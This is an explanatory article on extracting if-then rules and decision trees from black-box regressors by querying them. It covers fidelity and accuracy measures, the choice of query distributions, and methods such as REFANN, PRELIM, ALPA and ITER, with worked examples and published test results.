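# Explaining black-box regressors with rules and trees learned from queries: GridEx and other pedagogical methods

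## Black-box regressors, queries and surrogate rules

A regressor is a trained model that returns a number, such as a house price or a credit score, whereas a classifier returns one of a fixed set of categories. Many of the most accurate regressors are neural networks, and even someone who has every parameter of such a network cannot say in words how it gets from its inputs to its output. Researchers have therefore tried to restate trained networks in a readable form, usually a short list of if-then rules or a decision tree. The first such method dates from 1988, according to *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023), a review of 89 papers.

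Pedagogical methods feed inputs to a model, record the numbers it returns, and fit rules or a tree to those records. They don't use the model's internals, so they work on any regressor that someone can run.

Credit scoring shows why people want black-box models explained. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) cites a study of 500,000 records in which 29% of consumers had scores at least fifty points apart across the three big US credit bureaus. A gap of that size can cost a borrower tens of thousands of dollars over the life of a mortgage. The scores alone don't show where the three scoring systems differ, but a list of rules for each system might.

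### Why the weights do not read as reasons

A feedforward neural network passes its inputs through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds the results, and applies a fixed function to the sum, such as tanh, an S-shaped curve that flattens out at −1 and 1. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are close to the known values in the data.

Anyone with a trained network's file can look at every weight, but a single weight means almost nothing. In *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, Craven and Shavlik (1994) attribute this to the form in which networks store what they have learned, "large assemblages of real-valued parameters". In *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors*, Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues (2024) use the term distributed representation for an array of numbers in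 which no entry has a clear meaning without the entries around it.

A small example model makes this concrete, and it will serve for every method that follows:

f(x1, x2) = 4·x1, plus 6 when x2 exceeds 0.5, with both inputs between 0 and 1.

Written like that, the model needs no explanation, because it is clear that the output rises steadily with x1 and jumps once along x2. Suppose a network with one layer of ten tanh units has learned a close approximation of it. The network has 41 parameters (20 weights into the units, 10 out of them, and 11 constant offsets), and none of them has to equal 4, 6 or 0.5. Two networks can also compute the same function with weights that look quite different. For example, the output stays the same if the weights and offset going into one tanh unit change sign along with the weight coming out of it.

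### Surrogates, and two ways to score them

A model is a black box here when someone uses it only through its inputs and outputs, whatever they know about its internals. A query is one input given to the black box, together with the output it returns. A surrogate is a simpler, readable model fitted to those outputs. Guidotti and colleagues found that the field accepts only decision trees, rules and linear models as readable.

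Most of the surrogates in this literature rest on boxes. A box is a region with one interval for each input variable (the papers say "hypercube"), and a rule attaches a constant or a formula to a box. For the example model, a very short surrogate would be:

- if x2 is at most 0.5, predict 2;
- if x2 exceeds 0.5, predict 8.

The constants are the averages of f over the two halves. Every input matches a rule, so the surrogate's coverage (the share of the input space for which it gives an answer) is 100%.

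Whether the surrogate is any good depends on what one compares it with. Fidelity is agreement between the surrogate's outputs and the black box's outputs. Accuracy is agreement between a model's outputs and the true values in the data. Sabbatini, Ciatto and Omicini (2021), in *GridEx*, point out that the same scoring function can measure both, and for regressors they suggest the mean absolute error (MAE) and R². For n inputs, a surrogate g, and a target value tᵢ for each input xᵢ:

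MAE = (1/n) · Σ |tᵢ − g(xᵢ)|

R² = 1 − Σ (tᵢ − g(xᵢ))² / Σ (tᵢ − t̄)²

Here t̄ is the average of the targets. The target tᵢ is the black box's output f(xᵢ) for fidelity and the true value for accuracy. MAE is in the units of the output, and lower is better. R² is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for a model that always predicts the average, and negative for anything worse than that.

One score can be high while the other is low. For example, suppose the real quantity is just 4·x1, and the jump along x2 is an error the black box learned in training.

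- A surrogate that copies f exactly has perfect fidelity, yet it misses the truth by 6 on half of all inputs, an MAE of 3.
- The single rule "predict 4·x1" has perfect accuracy, yet its MAE against the black box is 3 and its R² is −0.74.

The second surrogate is worthless as an explanation of the black box because it leaves out the error an auditor would want to find.

R² compares the error with the variance of the target, here the example model's output. This variance depends on the query distribution, the probability distribution from which the queried inputs come. In the simplest case, x1 and x2 are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The term 4·x1 then has variance 4²/12 = 1.33. The jump adds 0 or 6 with equal probability, so its variance is 6² · ½ · ½ = 9. Because the inputs are independent, the two variances add up to 10.33.

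The two-rule surrogate reproduces the jump but ignores the slope, which leaves a mean squared error of 1.33, an R² of 1 − 1.33/10.33 = 0.87, and an MAE of 1. The surrogate uses only one of the model's two inputs, and its R² is high only because that input, x2, accounts for 9 of the 10.33 units of variance. A different query distribution would change those shares.

### What a method needs to know of the model

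By the mid-1990s there were enough extraction methods to need classifying. *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) proposed the classification that later reviews still follow. El Mekkaoui and colleagues list its five dimensions: the form of the rules, their quality, the computation needed to extract them, how easily the method carries over to other networks, and "translucency", the degree to which the method uses the network's internal structure. Later surveys have mostly sorted methods by translucency, which has three values.

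A pedagogical method requires only the ability to run the model. Its rules link the model's inputs to its outputs, so the method works the same way on a neural network as on another kind of model.

Decompositional methods need the network's weights and layout. They derive rules for each hidden and output unit separately, then chain these rules to connect inputs to outputs. Many of them assume that after training each unit takes only a few distinct values, roughly on or off.

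Eclectic methods fall between decompositional and pedagogical ones. They examine the units, but their rules relate inputs directly to outputs. Ciatto and colleagues do not use this category and call a method decompositional if it inspects any internal parameter.

REFANN, a decompositional method for regressors, shows what access to the weights buys and what it costs. Setiono, Leow and Thong, in *Opening the Neural Network Blackbox*, designed it for networks with a single hidden layer of tanh units and one output. It goes as follows:

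1. Train the network, then prune it, removing inputs and hidden units as long as the predictions do not suffer.
2. Replace the tanh curve of each remaining unit with three straight pieces.
3. Cut the input space wherever a unit passes from one piece to the next. With H hidden units this gives up to 3^H regions.
4. In each region that contains data, every unit is now a straight line, so the whole network reduces to one linear formula. Read its coefficients off the weights.

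One data set covered 209 computers, and the task was to predict processor performance from six hardware characteristics. Pruning cut the network from eight hidden units to one, and REFANN returned two rules. Under these rules, an extra unit of cache memory raises predicted performance by 0.31 for weaker machines and by 1.37 for stronger ones. The rules had an MAE of 13.02, compared with 11.52 for the network and 35.44 for ordinary linear regression.

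All three figures compare predictions with the true values, so they measure accuracy. The gap of 1.5 between the rules and the network is only a lower limit on the average difference between their predictions. That difference could be larger, because two models can have similar average errors but make them on different inputs.

Results on other data sets were less compact. For house prices in the Boston suburbs, Setiono and colleagues ended up with an average of 67.5 linear formulas for 506 records, or one for every seven or eight records, which is too many for a useful summary. The bound of 3^H also grows quickly. Eight hidden units allow 6,561 regions, and a hundred would allow about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Networks with more than one hidden layer are a further problem. A unit in the first hidden layer adds up the raw inputs, so the points where its curve bends form a straight cut through the input space.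 A unit in the second layer adds up values that the first layer has already bent, and REFANN has no step for handling this. Sabbatini and colleagues call it poorly suited to modern deep networks, which seems fair.

Pedagogical methods avoid these limits, but Ciatto and colleagues expect them to perform worse than decompositional ones because they have less information to work with. This is plausible but not a measured result, and the Boston result shows that full access to the weights does not guarantee a short list of rules.

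### Extraction as learning

The pedagogical approach owes much to a change of viewpoint in 1994. Several methods of the time searched for rules by testing which candidate conditions determined the network's output. Such a search can take a lot of computation. With 20 yes/no inputs, there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, ways to combine conditions, because a rule can require each input to be true, require it to be false, or leave it out.

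Craven and Shavlik instead treated the task as a learning problem, in which the target is the network's own behaviour. Ordinary data are limited, and collecting more takes time and money, but a trained network can return an output for any input with little computation. Their method therefore learned from both the original training examples and queries to the network. It produced plain conjunctions and "M-of-N" rules, which apply when at least M out of N conditions hold, and in their experiments it was more efficient than conventional search. Two years later they published TREPAN, which also uses queries but grows a decision tree.

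### Why a number is harder to put into rules than a class

Craven and Shavlik worked on classifiers, as did most later researchers. Ciatto and colleagues collected 132 extraction methods in their systematic review, and most of the 132 apply only to classifiers. Nearly half are pedagogical. The catalogue marks at least 18 methods as usable on regressors, of which at least eight are pedagogical. This count slightly overstates the work on regressors because it includes CART, a general algorithm from 1984 for growing decision trees from data, which becomes an extraction method only when trained on a black box's predictions. The catalogue is also incomplete, since the reviewers read only the first two pages of results for each search and followed up the bibliographies of earlier surveys. They warn that they may have missed work published under other names. They found runnable software for only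 27 of the 132 methods.

The task itself partly explains this neglect. A classifier's output stays constant over whole regions and changes only at the borders between them, so once a method has found the borders, each rule can be exactly right throughout its region. A regressor's output may change with every small step in any direction. A rule that predicts a constant can therefore be wrong almost everywhere it applies, and someone has to decide how much error to accept. El Mekkaoui and colleagues note that most methods for neural networks expect discrete inputs and outputs, and that continuous ones typically have to be divided into intervals first.

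The example model has both kinds of behaviour. Along x2 it acts like a classifier with one border at 0.5, so a single cut there captures the jump exactly. Along x1 it is a ramp, which constant outputs can only approximate as a staircase. Sabbatini and colleagues list this unwanted stepping among the drawbacks of ITER, an early pedagogical method for regressors. If a surrogate cuts x1 into k equal slices on each side of the jump, it needs 2k rules, and its MAE against the black box is 1/k. Two rules give an error of 1, four give 0.5, and twenty give 0.1. Only one input has a slope in this model. If five did, cutting each into ten slices would make 100,000 boxes.

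Rules that predict with a formula avoid the staircase. "If x2 is at most 0.5, predict 4·x1" and "if x2 exceeds 0.5, predict 4·x1 + 6" reproduce the example model exactly, with no more rules than the crude surrogate that ignored x1. REFANN derives such formulas from the network's weights. A pedagogical method must estimate both the formulas and the position of the cut from the black box's outputs, and the accuracy of its estimates depends above all on which inputs it queries.

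## Choosing the inputs to query

A pedagogical method needs a set of inputs to run through the black box before it can build any rules. These can be the training inputs, random draws from the full range of each variable, points generated to imitate the data, or points concentrated where the output is hard to predict. Different choices can produce very different surrogates for the same black box.

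### What queries add to the data

A tree grown directly from the training data, without the black box, would depend on which combinations of inputs the data happen to contain. According to *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020), an advantage of extraction is that queries can also cover combinations missing from the data.

The number of records matters because a tree divides them at every split. A tree with eight leaves averages 50 records per leaf if it starts from 400 records, and 12,500 if it starts from 100,000 queries. Most regressors can produce 100,000 outputs quickly on an ordinary computer.

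Queries also avoid the noise in the original targets. Two identical houses may sell for different prices, but a trained regressor normally returns the same number every time it receives the same input. Suppose the true values scatter around the example model with a standard deviation of 3. Noise alone then gives the average of nine records in a box a typical error of 3/√9 = 1. The black box's outputs add no such error, though their average still depends on which inputs are sampled from the box. More queries reduce this sampling error. In the half where x2 is at most 0.5, the average of ten uniform queries is typically off by 0.37, and the average of 10,000 by about 0.01.

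This doesn't remove any noise that the black box learned in training. If a few odd records pulled its outputs upwards in some region, those outputs stay too high.

### Reusing the training inputs

The easiest way to get queries is to keep the training inputs, discard their true targets and record the black box's outputs instead. Every query is then realistic, and the method requires no assumptions about how the data are distributed. *Pedagogical Rule Extraction for Learning Interpretable Models* (Arzamasov, Jochum and Böhm, 2021) lists 21 earlier pedagogical methods and the closest match to how each chooses its queries. Reusing the training inputs is the closest match for six of them.

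Its drawback is that there are only as many queries as records, and they inherit every correlation in the data. Suppose x1 and x2 are the readings of two sensors on the same machine, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the sensors have always agreed. Every training record then has x1 = x2. Call the shared value u, and let it be uniform between 0 and 1. On these records the example model returns 4u when u is at most 0.5 and 4u + 6 when it is larger. Now take this surrogate:

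- if x1 is at most 0.5, predict 1;
- if x1 exceeds 0.5, predict 9.

The constants are the correct averages for the two halves. Within each half the output is spread evenly over a range of 2, so the mean squared error is 2²/12 = 0.33. The two averages each lie 4 away from the overall mean of 5, which adds 4² = 16 to the variance and brings it to 16.33. The fidelity R² is therefore

1 − 0.33/16.33 = 0.98.

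That looks excellent, but the surrogate attributes the jump to the wrong input. The black box jumps when x2 passes 0.5, whatever x1 is. The mistake shows up when x1 and x2 are independent and uniform:

- Half the time the two inputs fall on the same side of 0.5, and the mean squared error is 0.33 as before.
- Half the time they fall on opposite sides. The surrogate then adds a jump that isn't there or misses one that is, and the mean squared error rises to 0.33 + 6² = 36.33.

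The average of the two is 18.33. The variance of the output under independent inputs is 10.33, as worked out earlier, so

R² = 1 − 18.33/10.33 = −0.77.

A tree that splits on x2 and predicts the same constants, 1 and 9, also scores exactly 0.98 on the training inputs. Because the two splits fit equally well, a tree learner's choice between them depends on something irrelevant, such as the order of the columns. On independent inputs, the x2 tree has a mean squared error of 2.33 and an R² of 0.77. Scores on the training inputs therefore can't show whether a surrogate has identified the right variable.

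Holding back some records for testing would not help, because x1 = x2 in those records as well. A fidelity figure therefore cannot be interpreted without knowing the query distribution used to measure it. The same two rules, compared with the same black box, score 0.98 under one distribution and −0.77 under another. Strongly correlated inputs cause a milder form of the same problem, because one can tell which input matters only from the few records where they differ.

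### Drawing each variable separately

One way to break the correlation is to draw queries uniformly from the smallest box that contains all the training inputs. In the sensor example this box is the whole unit square, so half of all queries have the two sensors on opposite sides of 0.5, and a tree learner quickly finds that x2 causes the jump. Of the methods listed by Arzamasov and colleagues, four come closest to uniform sampling, including Craven and Shavlik's 1994 method.

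The method is simple and covers the whole box, but the data may occupy only a small part of it. A single faulty record with x1 = 10 would stretch the range of x1 tenfold, and about 90% of the queries would then go to a region that contains only that record.

Correlated inputs waste even more queries. Suppose the two sensors agree to within 0.1 instead of exactly. The band of realistic readings then covers 19% of the unit square. With five such pairs of sensors, or ten inputs, it covers 0.19⁵ of the box, or about 0.025%, so only about one query in 4,000 would look like anything the machine has produced.

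Shuffling deals with the faulty record by randomly reordering the values in each column of the training data, independently of the other columns, and querying the resulting rows. Each variable keeps its own distribution, so the odd value of 10 appears as rarely as it did in the data. Some methods achieve a similar effect by fitting a separate distribution to each variable and sampling from it, which is roughly how TREPAN samples. Eight of the 21 methods on the list draw every variable separately, including the uniform methods.

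Shuffled and uniform queries can give different scores even when the inputs are independent. Suppose x1 is uniform but x2 exceeds 0.5 in only 10% of records. Shuffling preserves that 10%, whereas uniform draws raise it to 50%. With shuffled queries, the jump contributes 6² · 0.9 · 0.1 = 3.24 to the variance, for a total of 4.57, whereas with uniform queries it contributes 9. The earlier surrogate that predicts 2 and 8 has a mean squared error of 1.33 and an MAE of 1 under both distributions, but its R² is 0.87 with uniform queries and 1 − 1.33/4.57 = 0.71 with shuffled ones.

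Shuffling does not prevent impossible combinations of values. In a table of job applicants, it will pair an age of 20 with 35 years of work experience, and the black box will still return a number for this applicant.

### Drawing from a density fitted to the data

A compromise is to draw new inputs that resemble the data without repeating them. To sample from a kernel density estimate, one picks a training record at random and adds a small random amount to each of its values, so the new points stay near the old ones and roughly keep the correlations between variables. ANN-DT, a 1999 method that turns neural networks into regression trees, draws points uniformly from a ball around each training record. Other methods, such as that of Bastani and colleagues (2017), fit a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the data and sample from it.

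The size of the random amount controls how far the queries stray from the records. A common rule of thumb, which Arzamasov and colleagues use, sets it from the spread of the data and the number of records. For 100 records with x1 = x2, it gives a standard deviation of about 0.10. About 12% of the queries then have x1 and x2 on opposite sides of 0.5, which is enough for a tree learner to choose x2. Nearly all queries still stay close to actual sensor readings. With 400 records, the standard deviation falls to 0.08 and the share to 9%. More data therefore make the queries more realistic but less able to separate correlated inputs.

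Arzamasov and colleagues compared these options in a framework called PRELIM. Its main aim is to make readable models more accurate when data are scarce, and fidelity is a secondary measure. It works as follows:

1. Train a black box on the available records, and fit a generator, which is any procedure for producing new inputs, to the same records.
2. Draw inputs from the generator and record the black box's outputs for them.
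3. Add these queries to the original records, which keep their true labels, and fit a tree or a set of rules to the combined data.

The experiments used 30 data sets with continuous inputs and two classes. Training sets of 100 and 400 records were drawn from each data set, 25 times per size, and other records were used for testing. The black boxes were random forests and boosted trees, which both combine many decision trees. For tree surrogates, most generators added queries until there were 100,000 examples in total, so examples with true labels made up at most 0.4% of the combined data.

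The baseline was a tree grown from the original records without queries. When both trees were limited to eight leaves, the tree grown with queries from a kernel density was more accurate than the baseline in 70% to 77% of the roughly 750 comparisons for each black box and training size. When cross-validation chose the number of leaves, and the tree grown with queries could have no more leaves than the baseline, it was more accurate in 61% to 65% of comparisons. Across both versions of the test, the queries closed between 17% and 41% of the accuracy gap between the baseline and the black box.

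Generators that treated each variable separately did much worse. With 400 records and trees of limited size, drawing queries uniformly or from a separate distribution for each variable tended to give lower accuracy than using no queries. The clearest evidence is that a kernel density generator improved accuracy when it modeled all variables together but tended to reduce it when it modeled each one alone.

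Arzamasov and colleagues also tried real inputs that they had set aside without labels. These usually produced more accurate surrogates than inputs drawn from the kernel density, although the real inputs were never more numerous. So matching the joint distribution of the data more closely seems to help even when it means fewer queries.

When the trees had no tight size limit, almost every generator improved accuracy, including uniform draws. This may be because uniform queries make a tree use some of its leaves to describe regions without data. A large tree has enough leaves for these regions too, but a tree with only eight has fewer left for the regions where the data are.

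There are two reasons for caution in applying these results to regressors. First, Arzamasov and colleagues leave regression experiments with PRELIM to future work. The advantage of modelling variables jointly probably carries over, since it concerns the inputs and not the type of output, but these experiments don't show how large it would be for regressors. Second, the test favours generators that imitate the data, because the test records come from the same data sets, so it measures how well a surrogate performs on typical inputs. In the sensor example, the tree that split on the wrong sensor would get a perfect score on a test like this.

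### Concentrating queries where the output is in doubt

None of the distributions so far depend on the black box's outputs. Active learning uses the outputs already recorded to choose the next query, which can greatly reduce the number of queries needed. For example, bisection can locate the jump in the example model. With x1 fixed, the outputs at x2 = 0 and x2 = 1 differ by 6, so there is a jump somewhere between them. Bisection queries the midpoint, keeps the half that contains the jump, and repeats. After twelve queries in all, the jump lies in an interval less than 0.001 wide. Uniform random draws would need about 2,000 queries on average to do the same. Bisection relies on there being a single jump, which can't be assumed for an unfamiliar black box.

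Enric Junqué de Fortuny and David Martens developed two extraction methods from active learning, ALPA-R for regressors and ALPA for classifiers. An earlier method called ALBA worked only on support vector machines, a type of model whose border between classes depends on a limited number of training records. According to the University of Antwerp, ALBA generated extra points close to those records. ALPA looks instead for training records on which the black box has low confidence, so it also works on other classifiers. Arzamasov and colleagues set out its query-generating steps:

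1. Take the training records on which the black box's output is least certain. In the PRELIM tests these were a fifth of all records.
2. Pair each of them with the nearest record that the black box puts in the other class.
3. Sort the pairs by distance, closest first.
4. Place a new query on the line between the two records in each pair.
5. Repeat the previous step until there are enough queries. In PRELIM, cross-validation set their number at up to 2.5 per training record.

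The example model can be turned into a classifier that predicts whether the output exceeds 5, which happens exactly when x2 exceeds 0.5. Suppose the two training records closest to the border are (0.48, 0.48) and (0.53, 0.53). ALPA places new queries between them, which narrows down the position of the cut. But every point on the line between these records has x1 = x2, so ALPA could locate the cut very precisely without determining whether it applies to sensor x1 or x2.

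In *Active learning-based pedagogical rule extraction* (2015), Junqué de Fortuny and Martens tested ALPA on 25 data sets, with neural networks, support vector machines and random forests as black boxes. The extracted trees and rules had significantly better accuracy and fidelity than those from conventional learners.

ALPA did less well in the PRELIM experiments, where its queries tended to make the surrogate less accurate than the baseline with 400 records and trees of limited size. Arzamasov and colleagues point out that the original ALPA experiments kept the extracted models about as complex as the baseline but didn't control the complexity of the baseline itself, which could have made it easier to beat. Their own comparison also has a weakness, because ALPA could use at most 1,000 queries with 400 training records, while the kernel density had 99,600. This difference might partly explain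 ALPA's poor results, though uniform draws were also less accurate than the baseline even with 99,600 queries.

These steps must be adapted for regression because a regressor has no opposite class to pair a record with and usually gives no confidence score. Junqué de Fortuny and Martens had presented ALPA-R earlier, in *Active learning-based rule extraction for regression* (2012). It combines active learning with any existing rule learner, and they found that it improved accuracy and fidelity over conventional rule learning. Software for it came out the same year.

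Other signs can show where a regressor needs more queries. If the black box is an ensemble, its members' predictions may differ for an input, but seeing this requires looking inside the ensemble. A purely pedagogical method can compare its current surrogate with the black box and add queries where the error is largest. It can also check how much the output varies within each box of the input space, and GridEx draws extra samples per box for a related purpose.

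Large errors alone are a poor guide to which inputs to query. In *Pool-Based Sequential Active Learning for Regression*, Wu (2018) proposes that a query should be informative, representative and diverse. Roughly, this means that its output should improve the fitted model, that it should resemble many other inputs, and that it should differ from earlier queries. Wu writes about data that are expensive to label. When a black box takes little time or money to run, it is often easier to draw another 10,000 random inputs than to work out which ten would be best. Active learning helps mainly when each query costs money, when the number of queries is limited, or when the interesting behaviour occupies a small part of the input space. Even then, a region that has not been queried has no measured error, so nothing directs further queries there.

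Concentrated queries also distort averages. In the half of the example model where x2 is at most 0.5, the correct constant for uniform inputs is 2, and the surrogate's error is largest at the two ends of x1. If a method adds queries near x1 = 1, where the output is 4, until they make up half of the total, the average rises to 3. The method should therefore use the concentrated queries to find where to cut, and estimate the constants and the fidelity from a separate sample of the distribution of interest.

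### Queries far from the data

The distribution that matters depends on what the surrogate is for. The independent draws exposed the wrong sensor, but they can also produce a worse description of how the black box behaves in use. The table compares four surrogates of the example model, with the fidelity R² followed by the MAE in each cell.

| Surrogate | Sensors always agree | Independent uniform inputs |
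|---|---|---|
| Split on x1 at 0.5, predict 1 or 9 | 0.98, 0.5 | −0.77, 3.25 |
| Split on x2 at 0.5, predict 1 or 9 | 0.98, 0.5 | 0.77, 1.25 |
| Split on x2 at 0.5, predict 2 or 8 | 0.92, 1 | 0.87, 1 |
| Split on both at 0.5, predict 1, 3, 7 or 9 | 0.98, 0.5 | 0.97, 0.5 |

When the surrogate splits once on x2, the best constants for uniform queries are 2 and 8. But as long as the sensors agree, these constants give twice the average error of 1 and 9. Uniform queries favor 2 and 8 because they include inputs where one sensor reads high and the other low, which the machine has never produced.

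The data also do little to determine the black box's behaviour on those inputs. A network trained only on records with x1 = x2 could just as well have learned 4·x2, plus 6 when x1 exceeds 0.5, because both formulas match every training record. Details of the training, such as the random starting weights, determine which formula or mixture of the two it learns, so rules for the region where the sensors disagree would reflect those details.

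A model's behavior on inputs unlike its training data can still matter. If one sensor on a machine fails, the machine will start to produce such inputs, and its operator will want to know which sensor causes the jump in the model's output. Similarly, an auditor checking whether a credit model uses an applicant's postcode has to vary the postcode separately from income, even if the two nearly always go together in the data. For someone who only wants a short summary of the scores that real applicants receive, the same queries add unnecessary rules.

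The four-rule surrogate does well under both distributions, but it is twice as long, and two of its rules apply only when the sensors disagree. Whether those two rules are worth reading depends on how likely a sensor is to fail, which cannot be learned by querying the black box.

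## Growing boxes from single points: ITER

*ITER* (Huysmans, Baesens and Vanthienen, 2006) sets the boundaries between rules by growing boxes outwards from single points. The algorithm enlarges one box at a time by a small step, always in the direction where the black box's output changes least. It needs a trained regressor and the regressor's training inputs, and it works inside the smallest box that contains those inputs.

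### The procedure

Sabbatini, Ciatto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a unified model for symbolic knowledge extraction with hypercube-based methods*, give a clear account of the growth rule. In outline, ITER works like this:

1. Place a chosen number of starting points at random in the input space. Each one is a box with no width yet.
2. List the strips that could extend each box. A strip runs along one side of a box, and its thickness is the step size, a fixed fraction of that variable's range (0.05 by default). With k inputs, a box has 2k sides and so up to 2k candidate strips.
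3. Compare the black box's average output in each strip with its average in the adjoining box. The training inputs serve as queries, and ITER draws extra random points where there are too few of them.
4. Out of all the strips around all the boxes, add the one with the smallest difference, as long as that difference is within a chosen threshold. Boxes may not overlap, so none can grow past another.
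5. If no strip qualifies, start a new box in the part of the space that is still uncovered.
6. Stop when the boxes cover the whole space or the iterations run out.
7. Turn each box into a rule that gives an interval for every input and predicts the average output in the box.

On the example model, ITER can start from a single point at (0.3, 0.2), with a step of 0.1 and a threshold of 3. We assume it uses enough uniform queries to make sampling error negligible. The output doesn't change along x2 until the jump at 0.5, so the box grows down to x2 = 0 and up to x2 = 0.5. The next strip up differs from the box by 6, which is over the threshold. The box can still grow along x1, where the next strip differs from a box of width w by 2(w + 0.1). This difference rises from 0.2 for the first strip to 2 for the tenth and last. After 15 iterations the box fills the lower half of the square. A second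 box then fills the upper half, giving the familiar pair of rules that predict 2 and 8, with a fidelity R² of 0.87.

### What the settings do

The threshold controls how much the output can vary within a rule. At 1.1, a box in the example stops widening when it reaches 0.5, and ITER can reach the four rules that predict 1, 3, 7 and 9, with an R² of 0.97. At 7, the lower box absorbs the first strip beyond the jump. This raises the box's average from 2 to 3, so the next strip differs from it by only 5, and the box grows to cover the entire square. The result is a single rule, "predict 5", with an R² of 0. Because the threshold is in the units of the output, the user has to choose it again for each black box.

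The step size determines how precisely a box can locate a border. If the starting point is at x2 = 0.23, steps of 0.1 move the upper edge to 0.33 and then 0.43. The next strip runs from 0.43 to 0.53, with 30% of it above the jump, so its average differs from the box's by 1.8. With a threshold of 3, the box still absorbs the strip, and the border ends up at 0.53 instead of 0.5. Steps of 0.01 would put the border at 0.5, but the box would need about 150 iterations to fill the lower half instead of about 16. The number of iterations also rises with the number of inputs. A box that spans the full range of ten inputs takes about 100 iterations at a step of 0.1, and about 200 at the default of 0.05.

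More starting points mean more rules, because every point becomes a box and ITER has no step for merging boxes. In the example, two random points fall on the same side of the jump half the time. Their boxes then divide that side, and the surrogate has at least three rules when two would be enough.

The position of the starting points also matters. With the threshold at 1.1 and a start at x1 = 0.3, the strips to the left and right of the box always differ from it by the same amount, so small sampling errors decide which one ITER adds. Two runs on the same black box can therefore produce different explanations. The box may end up covering x1 from 0 to 0.5, which leaves room for exactly one more box of the same width, or it may cover 0.1 to 0.6, in which case that half of the square needs three rules instead of two.

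### How boxes leave gaps

Boxes can also block one another before they cover the space. Huysmans and colleagues illustrated this with two inputs, and the sketch below shows a similar arrangement. Each letter marks a 0.2 by 0.2 cell of the unit square, with x1 running from left to right and x2 from bottom to top. The dot marks a cell that no box covers.

```
D D C C C
D D C C C
D D . B B
A A A B B
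A A A B B
```

Box A can reach the middle only by growing upwards along its whole width, but D is in the way. Similarly, A stops B from growing left, B stops C from growing down, and C stops D from growing right. The gap is 4% of the square, and the surrogate makes no prediction for inputs that fall there.

This does not depend on the black box's outputs. A model that returned 5 everywhere would need only one rule, but boxes grown from four starting points could still end up in this arrangement.

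Huysmans and colleagues suggested two remedies. One is to start additional, smaller boxes in the gaps. One extra box is enough in the sketch, but the number grows quickly with more inputs. With k inputs, surrounding a box in the middle of the space takes at least 2k others (four for two inputs, 20 for ten), because a neighbour that touched the centres of two of the box's sides would overlap it. These neighbours have to be surrounded too, and they can leave more gaps where they don't line up. Sabbatini and colleagues, who tested ITER in their 2021 paper on GridEx, report that the extra boxes work well on simple data, but that on complex data they get smaller and smaller and the number of rules explodes.

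A list that long is of little use to a reader. *Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines* (Martens, Huysmans and colleagues, 2008) describes an experiment in which people answered questions about models presented as tables, trees or written rules. In every format, they gave far fewer correct answers about the more complex models.

The other remedy is a smaller step, which helps where a gap exists because a thick strip straddles a jump and exceeds the threshold. It doesn't help the four boxes in the sketch, which block one another at any step size. A smaller step also takes more iterations, so ITER becomes more likely to hit its iteration limit before it has covered the space.

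### Other limits

ITER can't handle categorical inputs. A step of 0.1 makes sense for temperature or income, but not for a variable whose values are "detached", "terraced" and "flat", which have no order or distance between them.

Constant outputs produce a staircase, and the rules are also long because each one has an interval for every input. With eleven inputs, each rule has 22 bounds, including bounds on inputs that don't affect the output. In the example, the rule that predicts 2 lists the full range of x1 alongside the one condition that matters.

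Sources disagree on whether ITER also works for classifiers. Martens and colleagues, who include all three of its inventors, list it for both classification and regression, while Sabbatini and colleagues describe it in 2023 as limited to regression by design. If two classes are coded as 0 and 1, the average output in a box is the share of queries in class 1, so the growth rule still makes sense, but an average of the codes for three or more unordered classes would be meaningless. In 2007 the inventors followed ITER with Minerva, which combines box growing with sequential covering, a strategy of learning one rule, setting aside the records it covers and repeating the search on the rest.

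### Test results

The abstract of *ITER* states that the extracted rules performed well in experiments comparing them with CART regression trees and various other techniques. Sabbatini and colleagues describe the 2006 results as very good when measured against both the data and the black box's outputs.

Their own tests, published in 2021, were much less favourable. They trained neural networks with one or two hidden layers on six data sets, including an artificial one from the 2006 paper, and ran ITER ten times on each. Every run began with a single box and ended when the boxes covered all the training records or after 600 iterations. The table gives the averages, with fidelity measured on test inputs.

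| Data set | Inputs | Boxes | Boxes with training data | Space covered | Test inputs without an answer | Fidelity R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 2 | 4 | 4 | 100% | 0% | 0.92 |
| Power plant | 4 | 329 | 16 | 91.8% | 9.1% | 0.91 |
| Airfoil noise | 5 | 113 | 64 | 97.9% | 1.7% | 0.55 |
| Energy efficiency | 8 | 55 | 25 | 83.5% | 3.3% | 0.92 |
| Gas turbine | 10 | 44 | 14 | 76.6% | 6.7% | 0.17 |
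| Wine quality | 11 | 23 | 11 | 62.3% | 7.8% | −0.12 |

ITER finished in 26 iterations on the artificial data. On four of the five real data sets, it used all 600 allowed iterations and still left some training records uncovered. On the fifth, airfoil noise, it covered every training record after 582 iterations, but 1.7% of the test inputs fell outside every box.

On the power-plant data, 313 of the 329 boxes contained no training records. ITER had mostly explored combinations of inputs that the plant had not produced, because its growth rule does not steer boxes towards the data. It draws random points in thinly populated strips, and so treats those regions like any others. It also averaged fewer than two iterations per box, so most of the boxes can hardly have grown.

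Deleting the 313 empty boxes would leave 16 rules with a respectable R² of 0.91. That figure somewhat overstates the surrogate's quality, because it can only cover inputs for which ITER makes a prediction. ITER makes no prediction for one test input in eleven, which is a serious fault that R² doesn't measure.

Fidelity was worst on the two data sets with the most inputs. On the gas-turbine data, the rules missed the true values by 8.77 on average, compared with 3.16 for the network. On the wine data, they matched the network less well than a single constant would have. The number of inputs doesn't fully explain this, because ITER scored 0.92 with eight inputs and only 0.55 with five.

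CART, trained on the same data, had higher fidelity than ITER on all six sets, which is in tension with the 2006 claim. Its trees with 15 leaves scored 0.96 on the power-plant data and 0.71 on the wine data. The comparison is less even for the gas turbine data, where CART scored 0.78 with 50 leaves and ITER had only 14 boxes containing training data.

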